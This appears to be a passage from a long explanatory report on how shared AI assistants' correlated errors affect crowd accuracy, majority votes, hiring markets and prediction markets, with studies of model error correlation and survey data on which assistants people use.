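The ideal shares are also hard to work out. Forecasters who estimate the best weights from past errors often do no better than a simple average. AI assistants have short track records because companies keep replacing their models.

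### Majority votes

An average can improve a little with every person who switches advisers, but the outcome of a majority vote can change abruptly when one adviser's share of the voters passes 50 percent.

Suppose three independent advisers are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a third of the voters follow each one. The majority is right whenever at least two advisers are right. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time.

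The result is the same with shares of 49, 26 and 25 percent, since any two advisers still control a majority. With shares of 51, 25 and 24 percent, the most popular adviser decides every vote, and the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. The 60/25/15 split removed much of the error from an average when the correlation was low, but in a vote it is no better than full convergence.

A person who consults several assistants directly can also learn from whether the assistants agree. In the three-adviser example, unanimous advice is right about 98.5 percent of the time. If the three always made the same errors, they would always be unanimous but right only 80 percent of the time. A user who saw three matching answers couldn't tell which situation they were in.

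Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often good independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers still take each side about 61 percent of the time. Frequent splits are therefore normal in a panel of good independent advisers. A panel that rarely splits may have correlated errors, though Sasahara and colleagues point out that it may also just be answering easy questions.

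*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) provides an extreme example from the stock market. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily buy and sell recommendations on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three made a recommendation on the same stock, they nearly always recommended buying, and their error correlation was 0.96. Zhang calculates that their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, whereas a majority of three independent advisers with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much the assistants agree in general, because it leaves out days when any of them made no recommendation on a stock. More than a quarter of all DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell, and many of those were left out for this reason.

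### Opinion leaders and the jury theorem

Political theorists argued about shared advisers long before AI assistants existed. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent, but people read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians. Critics such as the philosopher John Rawls concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to real voters.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, describes the usual way of modeling this influence, which goes back to Boland, Proschan and Tong. An opinion leader forms a view but doesn't vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy the leader and judge correctly, which has probability (1 − π)*p*. A large crowd overrules a mistaken leader only if this exceeds one half, so

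π < 1 − 1 ÷ (2p)

If voters are right 60 percent of the time on their own, a very large crowd is almost always right as long as fewer than one in six people copy the leader. If more do, the crowd is right only when the leader is. An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time would therefore make this crowd less accurate if more than a sixth of people copied it, even though each of those people would become more accurate.

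Karge shows that when the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two people's votes is π². When π is at its limit of one in six, the correlation is less than 0.03, which a pollster would probably ignore.

*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes that reliable leaders may harm a democracy's judgment and that unreliable ones may improve it. One possible explanation is that people have more reason to copy a reliable leader and so are more likely to pass the limit.

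The philosopher David Estlund (1994) defends the theorem against this objection in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, arguing that influence and independence are compatible. The theorem requires that one voter's being right doesn't make another more likely to be right, which can hold even when voters have common influences.

In Estlund's example, a leader is right 80 percent of the time. Two voters are each right 60 percent of the time, and each agrees with the leader 60 percent of the time. Both voters are right 36 percent of the time, as often as if they were independent (0.6 × 0.6).

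For this to work, voters have to know something about when to disagree. Estlund shows that following a leader doesn't in itself violate independence if leaders and voters are better than chance and voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. If a newspaper is right 70 percent of the time and a voter agrees with it on a random 70 percent of questions, the voter will be right only 58 percent of the time, less than the 70 percent required. If an assistant is right 80 percent of the time and people agree with it 90 percent of the time, they must be right 90 percent of the time, so every disagreement has to catch a mistake.

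However, Estlund's example has only two voters, and it can't be extended to a large crowd. When the leader is right, each voter is right 62.5 percent of the time, but both are right only 32.5 percent of the time, compared with the 39 percent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. They are also both wrong less often than expected. At most three voters could all be related to each other in this way. In a crowd of a million similar people, votes can be independent only if people are right about as often when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, which would mean they were hardly following the leader.

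Estlund's point about knowing when to disagree still matters for large crowds. If more than half of an assistant's users can spot its mistakes, the majority will be right even on the questions the assistant gets wrong, despite the correlation between their votes.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) accept that real voters aren't independent and argue that the nearly infallible crowd in Condorcet's theorem was never realistic. Suppose that in late 2007 a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still see the same misleading data about banks and use the same theories, so they may all make the same mistake. Voters are independent only once we hold fixed all the influences they share.

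A large crowd is almost always right on easy problems, where each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong on difficult ones, where each voter is more likely to be wrong. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy as it grows. If 80 percent of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, a huge crowd will be right about 80 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups still do better than smaller ones, provided that voters find problems easy more often than they find them difficult to the same degree.

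Without that condition, larger groups can do worse. Suppose each voter is right 99 percent of the time on half of all problems and 49 percent of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74 percent of the time, but a huge crowd is right only 50 percent of the time, because its majority is wrong on nearly every problem in the difficult half.

It is fairer to compare a shared assistant with the unaided majority than with an infallible crowd. A popular assistant helps the majority on some difficult problems and misleads it on some easy ones. Suppose most people copy an assistant that is right on 80 percent of questions. The majority becomes more accurate if it would have been right on 70 percent unaided, and less accurate if it would have been right on 90 percent.

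The assistant has the most influence on questions that divide people almost evenly. If 55 percent of people would be right on their own, a wrong answer from the assistant can reverse the majority once about 9 percent of people copy it. If 90 percent would be right on their own, 44 percent have to copy it. A correct answer can also reverse a wrong majority. If only 45 percent would be right on their own, this can happen once about 9 percent copy the assistant.

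### Firms that use the same algorithm

So far, the harm from shared advice has come from combining people's judgments. It can also arise when people compete for the same things, even if nobody combines their judgments. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the available applicant it ranked highest.

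The result depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice is on average better than its own second choice. Second, a firm that hires second does better on average if its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

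To see why, suppose an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If both firms use it, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, even though a fresh evaluation might have found someone better. Now suppose the algorithm gradually becomes more accurate, until a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. A firm with a human evaluator would do better if its competitor used one too, because a less accurate competitor leaves better applicants behind. Both firms would therefore be better off with human evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it, but both remain worse off than if they had both used human evaluators.

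The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. With three applicants and one common type of random error in the rankings, the firms' total benefit is about 4 percent lower when both use the algorithm than when both use human evaluators. In an example with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average benefit is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In one standard model of rankings, sharing an algorithm causes no loss, and in another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

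Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses its own source of advice. The limit holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as no applicant has negative value to a firm and each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

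Kleinberg and colleagues' proof compares the applicants hired under the best arrangement with those hired when firms choose for themselves. If other firms have already taken applicants worth at least half of the best total, the firms together have achieved at least half. Otherwise, firms could get at least half of the best total by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must be getting that much already. Kleinberg and colleagues call this answer reassuring, though losing half the possible value would still be serious. If rankings can be systematically wrong about the order of applicants, there is no limit on how much of the value firms can lose.

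These models apply to AI assistants when people use the advice to compete, for example when thousands of job seekers ask the same assistant which employers to approach. They don't apply to a crowd estimating inflation, since one person's estimate doesn't use up anything another person needs.

### What markets do with shared errors

Prediction markets also combine judgments. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. If many traders follow a mistaken assistant, someone who knows better can profit by betting against them, which moves the price back toward the truth. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes election markets in which many traders let their political preferences influence their bets, but prices stayed accurate because other traders set them.

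This depends on informed people being willing to trade. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, and shifted them more in markets with fewer traders. *Crowds Believe in You* also finds that prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. The paper argues that a distortion can survive if few informed people trade against it. An assistant's error could persist for the same reason, especially on obscure questions where hardly anyone has better information.

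*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. Advice from a popular assistant is close to public information, while the knowledge that could correct it is often private, so market prices may reflect the assistant's errors more fully than the corrections.

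In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), by contrast, shared judgments helped. The researchers simulated a market with AI traders and "noise traders", who don't trade on information about what an asset is worth. As AI traders replaced noise traders, prices moved steadily closer to the asset's true value. The AI traders agreed with each other and were right about whether the price was too high or too low. But noise traders are easy to improve on, and the simulation doesn't show what would happen if AI traders with a shared error replaced well-informed people.

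Begin and colleagues tested a market in which AI traders did share errors. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on questions with two possible answers, many of them about common misconceptions. The copies' error correlation was about 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. That difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly offered no large benefit. Forty copies were still equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters, while ten traders from two different model families were equivalent to about 2.2.

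## How alike the errors of different assistants are

Splitting a population among several assistants reduces the crowd's error far less when the correlation between the assistants' errors is 0.77 than when it is 0.2. Most measurements of the underlying language models suggest a high correlation, though researchers disagree about how much of it is due to the models and how much to the questions.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

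*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. One, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models, including versions of GPT and Claude, to 14,042 questions on academic and professional subjects.

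Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the actual average was 60 percent. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random choices would match about 13 percent of the time, but the average was 42 percent.

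Several traits predicted which pairs of models would choose the same wrong option. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company did so 6.6 percentage points more often than an otherwise similar pair, and two models with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. Models of similar size also matched more often. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. According to the regression's coefficients, two HELM models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points.

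People presumably prefer assistants they think are accurate. The few assistants that a population uses are therefore likely to be more alike than two models picked at random from a leaderboard, even if rival companies make them.

Checking one assistant's answer with another is also less useful when the two make similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model marked shared mistakes as correct, so models less accurate than the grader received inflated scores. The inflation was often largest for models from the grader's own company.

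More accurate models can be worth using even if their errors are more alike. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank real résumés, and measured how well the firms hired the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies. They did less well when each firm used a model drawn at random from a larger set, although those models' errors were less correlated. Firms did worst when they all used one model, but the researchers also drew that model at random, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when everyone uses the best one.

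*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure may exaggerate the similarity. If it is the share of wrong models that picked the most popular wrong option, it would still be 50 percent when only two models are wrong and they choose different options.

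A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the models' average accuracy was only about 74.6 percent, and the vote beat all but four of them, so it would have helped someone who had to pick a model blindly. It did much worse than independent voters would have, however. With 15 independent models of that average accuracy, a majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. (The average and the 98 percent are calculations from the published accuracies.)

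Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This isn't strong evidence of knowledge, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

### Forecasting yes-or-no events

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. Each model gave a probability that the event would happen, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Two further studies in the paper look for signs that human forecasters have absorbed the models' errors.

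The error correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The standard measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared error. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Claude scored 0.161, Gemini 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. However, the crowd could update its forecasts as news came in, while the models received only each question's title and background.

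Spiro doesn't report a score for the three models combined, but the published scores, biases and correlations are enough to calculate one. Averaging the three forecasts on every question would have given a score of about 0.150, only 0.011 better than the best model and still far worse than the human crowd. Subtracting 11 percentage points from every averaged forecast to correct the models' shared bias would have improved the score by about as much again, to about 0.138, but nobody could have known the right correction in advance.

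Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct answer with near certainty. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78 and the scores were much worse, at 0.212 for Claude and 0.100 for the crowd. The three-model average would have scored about 0.20. The filter also discards questions that were simply easy, and it keeps those whose answers leaked to only one or two models.

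The correlation is harder to interpret than the scores, because all the forecasting errors on a yes-or-no question are in the same direction. If the event happens, every forecast below 100 percent is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above zero is too high. The average therefore can't be more accurate than the closest forecast on any one question. Averaging helps only because different models come closest on different questions, and because confident mistakes add so much to the squared error.

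The models' errors therefore always share one component, the outcome itself. Three models that always answered 50 percent would have an error correlation of exactly 1. If half of all events happened and the forecasts were unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error correlation would still be about 0.74.

Spiro notes that the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing that range with the 0.77 for assistants is fair only if the human studies measured errors in the same way. The 0.77 also may not apply to quantities such as the inflation rate, because estimates of those can be either too high or too low.

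### Forecasts by newer models

More recent models give very similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup before they were played. The models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. The average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. This is a correlation between forecasts, not errors, so it isn't directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77.

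Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. Schröder and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, and the models averaged about 0.524, so the improvement was less than 1 percent. In Spiro's data, averaging improved on the typical model's score by about 15 percent. In both cases, the improvement equals the predictive diversity of the forecasts.

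The seven models may agree so closely because they are all near the best available forecast. With web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts two hours before kickoff scored 0.497, practically the same as the 0.498 for forecasts implied by bookmakers' closing odds. A population that relies on several good forecasters will have little diversity but also less error to remove.

The table compares the effect of combining models in three studies. The first column and the combined scores for the two forecasting studies are calculations from published figures.

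| Study and measure | Typical model | Best model | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Schröder and colleagues, Brier score from 0 to 2 (lower is better) | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.519 |
| Manrique and colleagues, share of answers correct | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Combining the models beat the typical model in all three cases, but beat the best model only in Spiro's. The World Cup differences are too small to be strong evidence, since no model was significantly more accurate than any other.

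A larger study found a similar pattern. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, sorted 70 models into overlapping groups that had answered the same forecasting questions and tested 1,121 pairs of models, leaving out the best model in each group. The simple average of a pair's forecasts was at least as accurate as both models in 66 percent of cases, but it matched or beat the group's best model in only 6 percent. When the researchers instead weighted the two forecasts, fitting the weights to a separate half of the questions, these figures rose to 96 and 28 percent.

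Combining models helps least when one is much better than the rest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which models ranked new ventures by their prospects. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was more accurate than any combination tested, even one that combined the top three models.

The choice of assistants can also matter more than their number. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 differed more from them, as did a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting.

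Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best team of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. The winning team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored the teams on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points. These differences are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same questions to pick the best of 101 possible teams and to score them. Still, the result suggests that a population divided between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would gain less than one in which some people used Grok 4.

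Leaked answers remain a problem in tests of newer models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about events on the prediction site Manifold and told them not to search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on an initial set of 208 questions, many of which had resolved before its training ended. It ranked ninth on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended.

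On those 94 questions, the simple average of all 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The models made the same confident errors, which averaging couldn't correct. A statistical combination that Douven fitted to older questions scored 0.241. It gave nine of the models negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven takes the weights as evidence that the combination exploits differences between the models' errors, because the larger weights went to models whose errors were less like the others', not to more accurate models.

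A population can't copy this method, because no assistant can have a negative share of users. Much of the improvement may also have come simply from making the forecasts less confident, which by itself would have moved the score toward 0.25.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Unrelated models can fail on the same questions because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and that two unrelated models each get every easy question and 60 percent of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 80 percent. They will both be right or both be wrong on 76 percent of questions, compared with 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²) if their errors were unrelated across the whole set. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

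Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that claims about "too much" agreement depend on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, which used a baseline in which models choose at random among the wrong options. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item so the method could also account for especially tempting wrong options.

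Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared. On HELM, some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent. The estimates of difficulty come from the models' own mistakes, so a set of similar models can look independent. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models appeared unrelated, because every mistake they shared counted as evidence that the question was hard. Their similarity became visible as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right.

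They found the same thing in a test where they knew which models were alike. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When compared only with each other, the random forests seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared once the researchers added models of other types.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement by hidden properties of the questions and models, so the analyst has to decide which kinds of agreement to treat as normal. They recommend trying several reasonable baselines and a varied set of models, and looking for an explanation when the results differ.

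When they did this, the HELM results remained ambiguous. The models differed mainly in overall ability, which could mean either that nothing else links their errors or that the models are too alike for other links to show. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups, which matched developers and model families rather than strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models is real.

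The hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark show why the distinction matters. Of the ten that the fewest models answered correctly, two depended on a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, and one concerned a court ruling that came after the models' training data. Another had an answer option in which the words and the numeral gave different percentages. A new assistant would probably get these four wrong too, however unusual its training.

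Correlated errors affect a crowd's accuracy in the same way whatever their cause, so the formula for mixtures uses the total correlation, including the part that comes from difficult questions. But the cause affects what might help, since training one assistant differently won't correct a mistake that comes from misleading evidence.

### Why models might learn the same mistakes

None of these studies trained large models that differed in just one respect, so the evidence about causes is indirect.

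One possible explanation for the similar errors is shared training data. Companies train their models on large parts of the public internet, where the same claims and omissions recur. Spiro found that the models' bias across topics resembled the bias of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, as one would expect if the models had learned from what people wrote. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's forecasts differ from other models' because of differences in its pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text, but they didn't test this.

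Another is fine-tuning, the later stage at which companies adjust a model's behavior. Many use people's ratings of answers for this, and Spiro suggests that models trained to please similar raters may express confidence in similar ways. Begin and colleagues attribute the shared errors in their simulated prediction market to this kind of training, but most of their traders were copies of a single model, so the result is weak evidence about models from different companies. Aitchison and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, and their results suggest that fine-tuning can also make a model's forecasts more distinctive.

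The direction of a shared error doesn't show which stage of training produced it. In the stock recommendations that Zhang collected, Claude recommended selling only 20 times out of 1,109. Training a model to be encouraging might cause this, but so might training it on the writings of stock analysts, who also seldom recommend selling.

Models may also inherit mistakes directly from other models, because developers sometimes train a new model on an existing one's answers. The clearest hint of a hidden connection comes from two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong options on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. General similarities in training data could hardly produce such a close match. The models might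 have a common origin, but nothing in the data shows that one learned from the other's outputs.

Similar architecture has the most direct statistical support of any cause, given the 7.6-point difference on Hugging Face. But models with the same architecture are often modified versions of the same released model and so share its training data too, which means the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of shared data.

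Assistants that search the web can also share errors because they find the same sources. In the World Cup study, the share of the models' explanations that mentioned betting markets or odds was 60 percentage points higher when the models had web access. Seven assistants that look up the same odds will give similar forecasts even if their training had nothing in common.

Finally, the errors of better models may become more alike because the easy mistakes disappear first. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports a test of seven models in 64 invented market situations. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in the part of their trading that didn't push prices toward an asset's true value, even after the researchers accounted for whether both models came from the same company. The same seven models make up all 21 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance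 suggests, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on the leaderboards.

As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is on questions with misleading evidence, a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. This raises the correlation between different assistants' errors without necessarily making crowds less accurate. Suppose that three equally popular assistants improve until their error variance is half of what it was, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The crowd's error variance still falls by 30 percent. But dividing people among the three assistants, instead of having everyone use the same one, now reduces the crowd's error variance by only about 7 percent, compared with a third before.

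## How people come to use one assistant or another

In the metawisdom experiments, each person chose one of three labelled aids for a single question, without knowing what anyone else had chosen. Outside the laboratory, people usually choose an assistant once and then use it for all sorts of questions. The label is a brand name, and nobody can tell from it how well the assistant will predict inflation. Many people never chose their assistant, because it came with their phone, job or search engine.

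### Counting users

OpenAI counts weekly users, while Google counts monthly users. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up by 200 million in two months. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Someone who opens Gemini once a month adds to Google's total but would usually be missing from a weekly count, so the gap between the two assistants is wider than the difference between these figures.

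The analytics firm Sensor Tower uses the same method to estimate monthly users of all the assistants. At the end of May, it put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent of the world market, Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at 10.3 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

The best general survey for the United States is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center questioned 5,119 adults in February. About half used chatbots, and 44 percent used ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks the same survey down by assistant. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American AI users in June which assistant they mainly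 used for each of six kinds of task. In Britain, the industry body UKOM measures the online audience of each service.

| What the figure counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users worldwide, May 2026 (Tech Newsday) | 1.1 billion | 662 million | – | 245 million |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 44% | 24% | 17% | 6% |
| US AI users who mainly use it, June 2026 (Zou) | 58% | 25% | 4% | 7% |
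| Its US users who have a paid plan, June 2026 (Zou) | 32% | 18% | 28% | 34% |
| UK monthly audience, December 2025 (UKOM) | 17.5 million | 4.3 million | 2.1 million | 0.5 million |

The British figures leave out AI features inside other products. IAB UK's *AI Usage Statistics* notes that the same measurement service also omits the Gemini and Copilot apps for Apple devices, so it understates the use of both assistants.

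Counts of site visits are much larger than counts of users, because one person can visit dozens of times. The British regulator Ofcom counted 1.8 billion UK visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, an average of 225 million a month. UKOM put ChatGPT's UK audience in September 2025 at 16 million, which implies about 14 visits per person per month.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a broader survey of six countries, found that 34 percent of people used generative AI each week and 22 percent used ChatGPT. In all these places, much of the public was still forming its judgments without an assistant.

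### How concentrated is that?

The formula for mixtures of advisers uses each assistant's share of the people taking advice. Zou's "main assistant" shares come closest to this, since they assign each person to one assistant. The squared shares of all eight assistants in the survey add up to a concentration index of 0.41, of which ChatGPT contributes 0.34. An equal split among about two and a half assistants would give the same index.

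With an index of 0.41, the population's error variance is about 47 percent lower than under full convergence if the correlation between assistants' errors is 0.2, but only about 14 percent lower if the correlation is 0.77.

Zou recruited respondents through Prolific, as Atwell and Twyman did for their inflation task. Zou's respondents may try more assistants than most people do. In the past month, 77 percent had used Gemini, while only about half of the chatbot users in the Pew survey ever used it. ChatGPT use was nearly the same in both surveys. Zou weighted the sample to resemble American AI users; weighting it to resemble all adults instead lowers ChatGPT's share to 52 percent and the index to about 0.37.

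The index varies by country and by measure. It is 0.44 when calculated from UKOM's audience figures, which is probably too high because some apps are missing from the data, and about 0.31 from Sensor Tower's worldwide shares. Both measures give a person's occasional assistant the same weight as their main one.

The index also varies with the question. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT has 39 percent of coding tasks, Claude 33 percent and Gemini 15 percent, so the index for coding is below 0.3. ChatGPT and Gemini have a larger share of requests for information than of coding, so people who ask about next year's inflation probably depend more on those two than programmers do.

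### One assistant or several

Estimates of how many people use more than one assistant range from 14 to 82 percent, mostly because researchers define "use" differently. The lowest comes from Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which tracks phone apps. The highest comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which recruited people largely from technology forums on Reddit.

| Who | What counts as using several | Share |
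|---|---|---|
| US chatbot app users, spring 2026 (Apptopia) | Opening two or more apps at least five times in a month | 14% |
| US AI users, June 2026 (Zou) | Naming different main assistants for different kinds of task | 43% |
| US AI users, June 2026 (Zou) | Having tried a second assistant | About 80% |
| 170 mostly technical users in many countries, late 2025 (Awan and colleagues) | Using two or more in six months | 82% |

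Apptopia's figure misses people who use one assistant on their phone and another on a work computer. Still, the British audience data also suggest that few people regularly use several assistants. The audiences of the individual services add up to 27.5 million, while 21.7 million people used at least one, so each person used about 1.3 services on average.

The lower figures matter more for a crowd's accuracy. A person who tried Claude once in March and asks ChatGPT about inflation in June has one adviser on inflation. If two people each gave equal weight to both assistants, the effect on the crowd's average would be the same as if one followed ChatGPT and the other followed Claude. Using several assistants therefore makes a crowd's errors more varied only to the extent that it shifts weight away from the most popular one.

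People who try a second chatbot don't necessarily use their first one less. Apptopia compared how long people spent in their old app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded a new one. In three of the four pairings it examined, they spent more time in the old app afterward. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, whose time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5 percent. People may download a second chatbot just when they are getting more interested in AI generally, which would explain why they also use the first one more.

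### How one decision reaches many people

In Atwell and Twyman's crowds, people used different aids because they differed from one another. When a phone maker or an employer picks the assistant, one decision replaces thousands of separate ones, and what those people knew about their own needs has no effect on which assistant they use.

Search pages reach the most people. Ofcom found that about 30 percent of UK searches in 2025 displayed AI overviews, the machine-written summaries above the links, and that most people who saw them had not been looking for them. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), by March 2026 Google had introduced its overviews in every country the institute surveyed except France. Six in ten American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI search summaries, far more than use ChatGPT. The concentration index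 includes these readers only if they also use a chatbot.

ClawBeat reports that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. If Google answered 30 percent of searches worldwide with an AI summary, as it does in Britain, it would be answering roughly one and a half times as many queries that way as the search-like queries ChatGPT handles.

Google's AI search summaries can diversify advice as well as concentrate it. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* puts the overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's at 95 percent. A ChatGPT user who also searches for the inflation outlook may get a second AI opinion without asking for one. For someone who uses no chatbot, the summary may be the only AI advice they see, and nearly everyone in that position gets it from the same company.

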